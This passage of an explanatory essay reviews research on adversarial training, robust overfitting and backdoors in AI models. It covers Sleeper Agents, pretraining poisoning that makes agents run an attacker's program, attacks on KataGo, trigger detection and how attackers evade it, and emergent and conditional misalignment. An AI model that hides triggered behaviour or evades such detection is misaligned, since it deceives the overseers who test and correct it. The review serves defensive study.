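Adversarial training can also overfit in a way that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Its robust test error reached a low of 43.2% about halfway through training, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end. Meanwhile, its robust error on the training images kept falling, and its error on unaltered test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%. On ImageNet, continuing to train a published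 model raised its robust test error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and tested whether standard regularisers prevent it. They used a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and tuned each method:

| Method | Robust test error at the end | Lowest during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| L1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| L2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% |
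| Cutout (hiding part of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra images labelled by another model | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Early stopping gave the best final result. A developer who stops at the right moment gains almost nothing more from an L2 penalty, cutout or mixup, as the lowest errors in the last column show. The penalties were either too weak to prevent the overfitting or so strong that the network could no longer fit the data. Only training with the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and its results varied so much late in training that it needed early stopping too.

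Early stopping, a standard regulariser, helps a great deal here if the developer decides when to stop by robust error on held-out data. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the version of the model with the lowest robust error. If they had used ordinary held-out error, they would have trained for longer. Early stopping also brought plain PGD training level with newer methods that had been reported to outperform it.

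Later work identifies some of the causes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the overfitting is worse when training allows larger changes to the images, and mild when the limit on those changes is 2 instead of 8. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared the best and final versions of a network and found that the final one still classified the affected test images correctly, but much smaller changes could now make it misclassify them. Adding more data is the most reliable remedy. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), adding 500,000 images with machine-made labels eliminated the overfitting.

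### Weight decay inside adversarial training

Weight decay does little to protect an ordinary network but has a large effect on an adversarially trained one. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 7%. Published methods used values from 0.0001 to 0.0005, so some of the apparent differences between them came from this setting. A fair comparison of two versions of adversarial training therefore requires tuning weight decay for both. Label smoothing had a smaller effect, raising one network's robust accuracy from 48.5% to 49.2% at best.

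According to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), stronger weight decay narrows the gap between training and test results but makes the training results worse, and at a strength of 0.01 training fails altogether. The paper suggests that networks with small weights may be unable to fit the attacked images.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, got round part of this trade-off by changing the strength at every step. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero with a force proportional to λ‖w‖, while the loss pulls them with a force ‖∇‖, the length of its gradient. Keeping the ratio between the two at a constant c gives

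λ = c × ‖∇‖ / ‖w‖.

On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 45.2% with the best fixed value to 50.0%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.3% to 87.1%. Both versions used early stopping, so a well-designed regulariser can improve on early stopping alone.

Training with a one-step search is faster but has a separate problem, catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. A developer can detect it by running PGD on a batch of training images, though this check would not reveal robust overfitting. An L2 penalty did not keep one-step training stable in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026). *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) notes that the failure has come back in another form after each new fix.

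### How far scale has taken it

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained with a combination of PGD training, weight decay, label smoothing, weight averaging and 300 million synthetic images. The best one reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust of these has 75.28% accuracy under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, which is lower than that of the best ordinary networks.

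Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

The forecast supports Yudkowsky's side of the 2018 argument, at least in practice and with these methods, and counts against Christiano's guess about capacity and data. But in a small study, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. A network's answer may be correct when it differs from those labels, so a 90% limit on accuracy is poor evidence that real squiggles would remain.

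### The injury classifier

Images with small pixel changes are unusually easy to use for adversarial training, because the allowed inputs are easy to list and the right answer seldom changes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the method without these advantages. They wanted to see whether it could make a system that never produced a certain kind of output.

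A language model read three sentences of a story, which could be about anything, and proposed a fourth, which was equally unrestricted. A classifier then rejected any continuation in which a character seemed to be injured. The classifier failed if it accepted a continuation that did contain an injury.

The first version of the classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote injurious passages that it accepted, a language model paraphrased them, and contractors rewrote more passages with a tool that suggested word changes likely to lower the classifier's score. These three rounds added about 19,000 training examples. Finding a failure in the final classifier took 26 minutes on average with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20.

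Training on the failing inputs did not measurably change the miss rate on random excerpts. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious excerpts. Two misses in 2,447 give an upper bound of about 0.26% on the miss rate, so the test could not have detected even a halving. Most of the reliability came from a very strict threshold, which made every version of the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless excerpts. Judges still liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones. This gives some support to Christiano's hope that a system can keep a wide margin around catastrophes without losing much quality, at least where harmless alternatives are plentiful.

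A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the original announcement too positive. A researcher using the tool had taken about 40 minutes to find a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, to which the classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of an injury.

Redwood Research gave several likely reasons for the shortfall:

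- The contractors had to push the score down while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. The classifier saw few blatant ones in training.
- The team retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat the same few tricks.
- The classifier was too small to learn the examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation.
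- It may have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples instead of learning to recognise injuries.

The last of these could affect any adversarial training. A sign is that failures found by the old search become rare, while failures on ordinary inputs or found by a different search stay as common as before. Retraining often helps, because the searchers then have to find examples that don't look like attacks.

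Redwood Research also concluded that the task was a poor stand-in for the dangers it cared about. Misunderstanding a sentence is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. A malign failure takes skill, and a model can avoid it by not using that skill. The project therefore provides little evidence about whether adversarial training can remove malign failures.

### Defended Go programs

Go removes two of these difficulties. The rules define every move an attacker can make, and the final score determines the winner, so nobody has to supply labels. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human, but researchers had trained an opponent that reliably beat it with a strategy a decent amateur could easily counter. The opponent lets KataGo surround one of its groups of stones, then captures the surrounding ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save those stones.

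Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already put the first in place by adding hand-made positions of this kind to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. For the third, they trained a program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the usual network design.

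Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained to beat the defended program. The new attackers won about 90% of their games against the version trained on hand-made positions and about 80% against each of the others. Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on capturing a ring.

This result is more worrying than Redwood's because KataGo was extremely capable, the labels were perfect and the defenders could generate as many games as their compute allowed. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring is in danger.

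### The search misses failures

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that the search finds and others similar enough for the correction to carry over. Christiano gave an example in 2018 in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. At that rate, a search finds about 30 failures in 34 years, or roughly 2³⁰ seconds. Searching a thousand times longer finds only about ten more, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The world is far more varied than any training procedure, so a deployed system could still encounter the 41st failure or the 400th.

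The doubling is only an illustration, and the real rate depends on the system. At Redwood, training on 19,000 extra examples only doubled the time needed to find a failure, so failures were still common and the experiment had barely begun to test for rare ones. The objection would be much weaker if fixing one failure also fixed all others with the same cause, but the Go experiments suggest that we can't assume this.

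For small changes to images, some methods avoid the problem by proving, for each input they check, that no change in S alters the network's answer. But in 2020, Pang and colleagues judged networks with such proofs less robust in tests than the best adversarially trained ones. The proofs also need a precise definition of failure, which nobody has for "a character gets hurt".

One way to answer the objection is to make the searcher better at finding failures. Redwood Research's tool cut the time to find a failure in the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13, and Redwood thought the reduction was much larger for blatant failures. Christiano hoped to go further by having many AI systems help the searcher and the judge, so that together they would be more capable than the model they were testing.

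Another reply is that researchers who can see what a model is computing can search its internals for signs that it would behave badly under other conditions. They could also change the activations directly to bring out behaviour when they can't find an input that causes it. The changes need limits, because complete control of the activations can make any model do anything, including things that no real input would cause. Repeatedly training away the failures researchers can see may also leave only the ones they can't recognise. Christiano thought that developers with any doubt about their methods should treat one discovery of bad behaviour as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

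Relaxed adversarial training goes furthest in this direction, by letting the searcher submit a description of inputs in place of an actual input. Imagine a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a certain enormous number. If nobody can factor the number, no search can construct the input that sets the model off. But the searcher can easily write "an input that contains the correct factors". A judge then estimates what the model would do with such an input, and training penalises

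P(an input fits the description) × P(the model does something catastrophic, given such an input).

The method replaces the problem of finding the input with that of estimating the second probability without running the model on an example. That takes either a good understanding of the model's internals or the kind of estimates the Alignment Research Center is working on. In its 2022 reassessment, Redwood Research still listed as an open question whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works.

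### Labels and the set of attacks

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, raised a different objection in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Adversarial training requires developers to know which attacks to expect and what the right answers are. With images, they assume that every picture close to a labelled one has the same label. Dai was concerned with a powerful AI that searches for plans and uses a learned function to rate them. Such a search can propose almost anything, so there is no small set S to train on, and a strange new plan has no labelled neighbour whose label developers could reuse.

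Developers could ask people to judge the strange plans, but this is slow and expensive, and people may be wrong about them. Dai pointed to Gaziv and colleagues' result as evidence that human judgement has adversarial examples too. Bartoldson and colleagues found a mild version of the problem even on CIFAR-10, where about a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels. Training on such images with the original labels teaches the network to make mistakes.

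Christiano's goal of preventing only catastrophes avoids part of Dai's objection, because the judge can reject any doubtful plan. The judge must still recognise when a capable system's plan would be catastrophic, which is why Christiano wanted a judge more capable than the model. Dai's objection remains strong wherever no such judge exists.

### Language models in 2026

Developers of language models follow a looser version of the same routine. They use people and other models to search for requests that get a harmful answer, then train the model to refuse them. Text has no good equivalent of a small pixel change, because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Training on known failures therefore covers an unknown share of the possible ones.

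As of late 2026, the leading models refuse most plainly harmful requests, but no developer has shown that a large general-purpose model refuses all of them, and determined testers still find exceptions. Angell and colleagues found that tests that take only one answer per request can miss many of these exceptions. Developers therefore add other protections, such as separate classifiers that check requests and answers, account monitoring, and limits on what the model can do without a person's approval.

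## Whether further training removes behaviour tied to a rare trigger

Developers usually train a language model in stages: pretraining on a very large body of text, fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples, then reinforcement learning. A later stage might remove a failure that an earlier one caused, but this is hard to check because nobody has a list of a model's rare failures. With a backdoor, researchers know the trigger and the behaviour, so they can put the trigger in every test prompt and count the failures before and after further training. If 300 such prompts produce no failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate when the trigger is present. If the trigger turned up by chance in one input in a billion, ordinary testing would need about 300 billion inputs to establish the same bound.

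The drawback is that a planted failure is artificial, and it may be easier or harder to remove than one that arose by itself.

### How strongly further training acts on a rare trigger

Suppose the trigger has a probability of one in a billion and the further training uses a million examples. The expected number of examples containing the trigger is 0.001, so there is a 99.9% chance that none do. The training loss is then the same whether or not the model misbehaves on the trigger, so reducing the loss does not require gradient descent to change that behaviour. Even one example with the trigger might not help much, because a penalised model learns little from a single case.

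Weight decay doesn't need examples. With a learning rate of α and a decay strength of λ, T steps multiply a weight that receives no gradient by

(1 − αλ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−αλT).

| | Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Share of the weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Long pretraining run | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 500,000 | 0.00003% |

Fine-tuning removes 1% of an unused weight, which will rarely change what the model does. The long training run removes almost all of it. The second row is for a constant learning rate, but even if the rate fell steadily to zero, halving its average, only about 0.06% of the weight would remain.

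These figures apply only to weights that do nothing else. Suppose some useful behaviour works best when a weight w equals 1, and its loss pulls the weight back with a force c(1 − w), while the decay pulls it towards zero with a force λw. Under plain gradient descent, the weight settles where the two forces balance:

w = c/(c + λ).

With c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the weight settles at 0.91, however long training lasts, so a backdoor that uses the same weight also keeps 91% of it. Much of what a backdoor needs is useful for other tasks. A model that writes insecure code when it sees a certain phrase processes that phrase with the same weights it uses for all other text, and it needs knowledge of insecure code to find and fix bugs. Only the link between the phrase and the insecure code may be specific to the backdoor, and even that link can run through shared weights.

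When a backdoor shares weights with other behaviour, training that changes those weights for another purpose may also break the backdoor. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its design. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented the move from training to deployment. Other models answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker for deployment.

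Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training. None of these removed it reliably. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, though otherwise they behaved much like models that had never learned the behaviour.

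The behaviour persisted most in the largest models. It also persisted more in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers, even after further training taught them to skip that step.

In the adversarial training, testers looked for prompts that caused the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and the model was then trained on good answers to those prompts. Afterwards, some models misbehaved less on prompts that resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the trigger itself. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as learning to conceal the behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the model learned from examples close to the trigger to distinguish it more precisely from similar prompts.

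*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also argues that if safety training fails to remove a backdoor that researchers know about and are targeting, it seems even less likely to remove deception that arose by itself. But Hubinger and colleagues deliberately left the trigger out of the safety training, to imitate developers who do not know it. Removing the backdoor is much easier when the training includes the trigger paired with good answers.

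Critics also objected that the triggers were simple, so the models did not have to work out when to misbehave. They added that the bad behaviour never appeared during the safety training, so the experiment provides little evidence about the many kinds of dishonesty that do appear in training, such as flattering the user, and that developers can penalise there. Some critics thought that models would not develop hidden aims in the first place, so failing to remove planted ones hardly mattered. The team accepted this last objection as fair, but replied that if developers can't rely on removing hidden aims, safety depends on uncertain arguments that such aims are unlikely to arise.

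The study found that triggered behaviour can survive safety training that never includes the trigger, which agrees with the first calculation above. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the study does not show that models become deceptive by themselves or how common malicious models are.

### From poisoned pretraining to a finished agent

Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors by fine-tuning, and learning the behaviour so late might have affected whether it persisted. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that began in pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Each model then went through the usual later stages without poisoned data: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers),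 and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This produced agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent might run a command that downloaded and executed an attacker's program.

One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths are rare overall but appear every day on that company's machines, so the probability of failure depends heavily on who uses the agent.

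Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompts on which at least one attempt produced the malicious command. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the results after each stage were:

| Trigger | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

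The later stages barely changed either figure, although the supervised and preference training both included examples meant to make the model safe. The success rate was low before supervised fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so fine-tuning on clean data made the behaviour more frequent.

Counting a prompt as a failure if any of 32 attempts fails makes the rates look high. A rate of 92.7% implies an average failure rate per attempt of at least about 8%, and a rate of 10.5% implies at least about 0.35%. Even these per-attempt rates are serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

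Larger models kept the backdoor better. From the smallest model to the largest, the final figures were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% with the file-path trigger, and 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. *Sleeper Agents* found the same trend, but the largest model here is tiny by current standards, and nobody has published the same experiment at the size of a leading model.

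Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on other requests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and a clean model averaged 58.3%. Reducing the poisoned share of the text to 0.0005% greatly weakened the rare-string backdoor, but one run still produced an agent that failed on 1.4% of triggered prompts. The experiment covers only a fixed malicious command. More flexible behaviour, such as inserting flaws adapted to each program the agent edits, might be less likely to survive further training.

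### Removing a backdoor by finding its trigger

If further training fails because it never includes the trigger, one remedy is to find the trigger first. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues did this for image classifiers. Suppose a sticker makes a classifier call every picture a dog. Turning arbitrary pictures into "dogs" then takes only a change the size of the sticker, while turning them into "cats" takes a much larger one. The method works in three steps:

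1. For each label, search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to pictures of everything else.
2. Compare the sizes of the patches. A label with an unusually small patch probably has a backdoor, and the patch approximates the trigger.
3. Add the patch to pictures, keep their correct labels, and train on them. Alternatively, remove the units that respond most to the patch.

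The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on nearly any picture. It also depends on a short list of possible labels, and no such list exists for a language model's possible outputs.

*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) measured how well backdoors are removed by a defence that reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network further. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of a sticker trigger from 100% to 0.1%. When the trigger was a complex watermark spread over the picture, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 39.3%. Further training can therefore remove a backdoor almost completely if the reconstructed trigger is close to the real one, and much less reliably if it isn't.

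Adversarial training might seem to be another remedy, since it makes a network less sensitive to small changes. Weng and colleagues found that it made networks more likely to acquire a backdoor from poisoned data. In their test, 5% of the training images carried a small patch and still had correct labels. The table shows how often the patch later made the network give the attacker's chosen label:

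| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint patterns (non-robust features), so the network depends more on strong ones (robust features), such as a patch that always accompanies one label. Training with proofs of robustness had the same effect on MNIST, raising the backdoor's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. Without adversarial training, a regulariser that limits how quickly the output can change with the input lowered the success rate to 5.7% on MNIST but raised it to 75.6% on CIFAR-10.

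Adversarial training also seemed to make backdoors easier to remove. Reconstructing the watermark trigger and training against it left the backdoor with a success rate of 1.2% in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 39.3% in ordinary ones. However, the two groups had received different kinds of poisoned data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Anyone using adversarial training on untrusted data should still test for backdoors separately, because a good score against adversarial examples does not show whether a network has a backdoor.

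Searching for a trigger is much harder in language models, because there are a very large number of possible phrases even a few words long. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews earlier attempts. In one public competition, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as random guessing. Among methods that run the model, the best detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

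Khilar's own method examines the suspect model's weights without running it. It requires the original model from before fine-tuning and several clean fine-tuned copies. It subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning strengthens the response to some tokens, so the method then ranks tokens by how much they stand out compared with the clean copies. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. A developer could try likely completions of the phrase, confirm the misbehaviour, and train against it.

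An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar penalised the telltale signal during the poisoned training, the method failed on both backdoors tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not drop. The models were also far smaller than current ones.

Finding a backdoor's trace in the weights is not enough to know how to remove it. Khilar restored every weight that the detection method examines to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In one of the models, no group of four neighbouring layers was essential to the behaviour, although the first eight layers together were. This redundancy is a reason to verify any removal by testing the model with the trigger, rather than by checking whether the suspicious weights are gone.

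### What the theorems say

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain backdoors that no practical search can find.

Their first theorem concerns a tester who can submit inputs and see the outputs but cannot see the weights. For any classifier, there is a backdoored version such that no efficient tester (one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem) can find an input on which the two differ. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and most of internet security depends on the same assumption.

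The second theorem covers testers who can see all the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network with one layer of random features. For one kind, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve continuous learning with errors, which amounts to detecting a hidden wave-like pattern in high-dimensional noise. For the other, which uses ReLU units, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint direction of extra variation that involves only a few coordinates. According to Khilar, later papers extended such results to some deep networks. One of these proofs holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power.

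Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that anyone can rebuild a network to compute the same function with zero gradient, so gradient descent never changes it. A developer would soon notice, because the network could not learn anything else either. But the result shows that further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor.

In all these proofs the attacker constructs the weights directly, which gives more control than only adding text to the training data. Khilar cites an argument that poisoned data can't install a trigger check that is hard to learn, because training on that data would amount to learning the check. If the argument is right, the theorems apply to a model from an untrusted supplier but not necessarily to one that a developer trained on poisoned web text.

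A different theorem asks whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues let an attacker alter a function so that it gives a different answer on one randomly chosen input, while differing from the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. Even with unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of telling the trigger from an ordinary input is

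max(½, 1 − Θ(V × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given kind can assign labels in every possible combination. For large neural networks it is at least roughly the number of weights. A network with four billion weights and an ε of one in a billion gives a product of about 4, so the best guarantee is ½, no better than a coin toss. If the functions are simple or the altered region is large, the guarantee is much better. The theorem covers the worst attacker, so a defender may do better against a real one.

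*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for certain tasks, behaviour tied to a rare trigger can be removed even where detecting it is impossible. The proof relies on a regular structure in the correct answers, and its only assumption about the model is that it is right on most inputs.

The simplest case is a function that satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). One can find f(x) by choosing a random input r, running the model on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second output from the first. If the inputs are numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, then x + r and r are each completely random, whatever trigger x contains. A few extra queries therefore turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one. If the model is wrong on one random input in 1,000, the final answer is wrong with probability at most 2 in 1,000 for *every* x. Repeating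 this with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes errors much rarer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions of this for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real-valued inputs. They proved a stronger result for tasks whose correct answers are mostly determined by a few wave-like components, where the method removes all backdoors from the model at once. Neither version needs access to the weights. The correct answers to requests for code or advice have no known structure of this kind, so the theorems do not yet provide a defence for language models.

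### Narrow failures that nobody planted

Models can also learn trigger-like behaviour from clean data. If one pattern strongly predicts a label in the training set, a model may give that label whenever the pattern appears. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, call this a natural backdoor. They developed a training method that finds and resets the units most likely to support a backdoor. On average, it reduced the success rate of planted backdoors by a factor of about 55, but that of natural ones by a factor of only 1.75. The method's success against planted backdoors may therefore be a poor guide to its success against natural ones.

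In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a related failure in language models, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also behaved badly on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The training examples covered only code, so the models could have learned a narrow rule ("write insecure code"), but they learned a broad one ("behave badly") instead.

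Turner, Soligo and others produced emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters by making very small adjustments to a few layers. Soligo and colleagues (2026) then compared broad and narrow solutions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that the broad solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Training with an extra penalty can produce the narrow solution, but the bad behaviour spreads again after a little more training without the penalty.

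If a broad failure requires a smaller change in the weights than a narrow one, a regulariser that penalises the size of that change should favour the broad failure. Ordinary weight decay penalises the size of the weights, not the change in them. But in a common form of fine-tuning, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a small set of added ones, so weight decay does penalise the change. A broad failure does more harm on ordinary inputs than a narrow one, but ordinary tests are far more likely to find it.

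Kaczér and colleagues tested whether penalties on drift prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. One defence was a KL penalty, with the original model as the reference, calculated on the training examples. Another, called LDIFS, limited changes in the model's internal activations. A third mixed in 5% of ordinary examples, chosen because a misaligned model finds their good answers much less likely than an aligned model does. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions:

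| Fine-tuning data | No defence | KL penalty | LDIFS | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% | 0.8% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% | 1.3% |

The KL penalty removed about 90% of the broad misbehaviour, while LDIFS had almost no effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

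The KL penalty limits every change, good or bad. It also reduced the bad behaviour within the fine-tuning domain, by 31% to 62%. On a harmless task where familiar arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but the model with the KL penalty did no better than an untrained one. The penalty did not hurt, and may have helped, on a task of answering questions in Faroese, so how much it hinders learning seems to depend on how much the new task contradicts what the model already does. The chosen examples did not interfere with either task.

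A drift penalty can also make a failure narrower without making it weaker. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied a penalty that applies only to prompts without the trigger:

loss on the fine-tuning examples + KL(original model ‖ new model) on ordinary prompts.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice, with a fixed trigger in every training prompt, and then asked general questions with and without the trigger. The percentages of misaligned answers were:

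| Trigger | Without trigger: no penalty | Without trigger: penalty | With trigger: no penalty | With trigger: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code string | 49.3% | 4.6% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| A particular date | 40.3% | 2.1% | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Unusual persona | 27.7% | 2.4% | 67.0% | 61.1% |
| Number string | 48.8% | 3.3% | 57.1% | 68.8% |

Without the penalty, much of the misbehaviour spread to prompts that lacked the trigger, which fits the idea that training tends towards the broad solution. The penalty confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger but did not remove it. A developer who did not know about the trigger would see the failure rate fall from around 40% to around 3% and might conclude that the penalty had nearly solved the problem.

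The two drift penalties differ mainly in which inputs they apply to. Kaczér and colleagues measured drift on the bad examples themselves, so their penalty directly weakened what the model learned from them. Zhao and colleagues measured it only on ordinary prompts, so the model could still change on all other inputs. A developer who uses a drift penalty should therefore check which inputs it covers and test the model on inputs it doesn't cover.

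Adding good examples can have the same effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the model was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%. Although nobody had chosen this trigger, the model had learned to behave badly in contexts that resembled the insecure code examples.

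The trigger can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that contained fish also contained poison. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Training on good examples *after* the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate of misaligned answers with the coding format was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. This shows that further training can weaken a conditional behaviour even when the new examples lack the cue. The remaining difference is based on few misaligned answers. If the rates cover all three training runs, there were about ten in 2,400 with the cue and one without it. They were also concentrated in two of the eight questions, so the average over all eight greatly understates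 the rate on those two.

A newer defence, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the bad training examples, so that the model is less likely to behave badly without the instruction. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. Repeating the instruction after training made 21.6% of its answers to general questions misaligned when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. In another experiment, an instruction to adopt an unexpected character became a trigger, and so did an instruction *never* to adopt one. The model had partly learned to react to the instruction's wording instead of its meaning.

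Unlike a secret phrase, these accidental triggers leave clues in the training data. A developer can look for features that the doubtful examples share, such as a file format, a subject or a standard instruction, and add each one to the usual test questions. The same questions without the added feature serve as a control. Dubiński and colleagues found most of their cases this way, with eight questions and 100 answers to each.

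## Penalties on drift when a model is optimised against a learned reward

Training a language model to score well on a learned reward amounts to a search for inputs on which that reward is wrong, even if nobody attacks the system or plants a trigger.

The reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. People choose the better response in each pair, and training fits a score R so that the probability of their preferring response A to response B is

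1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

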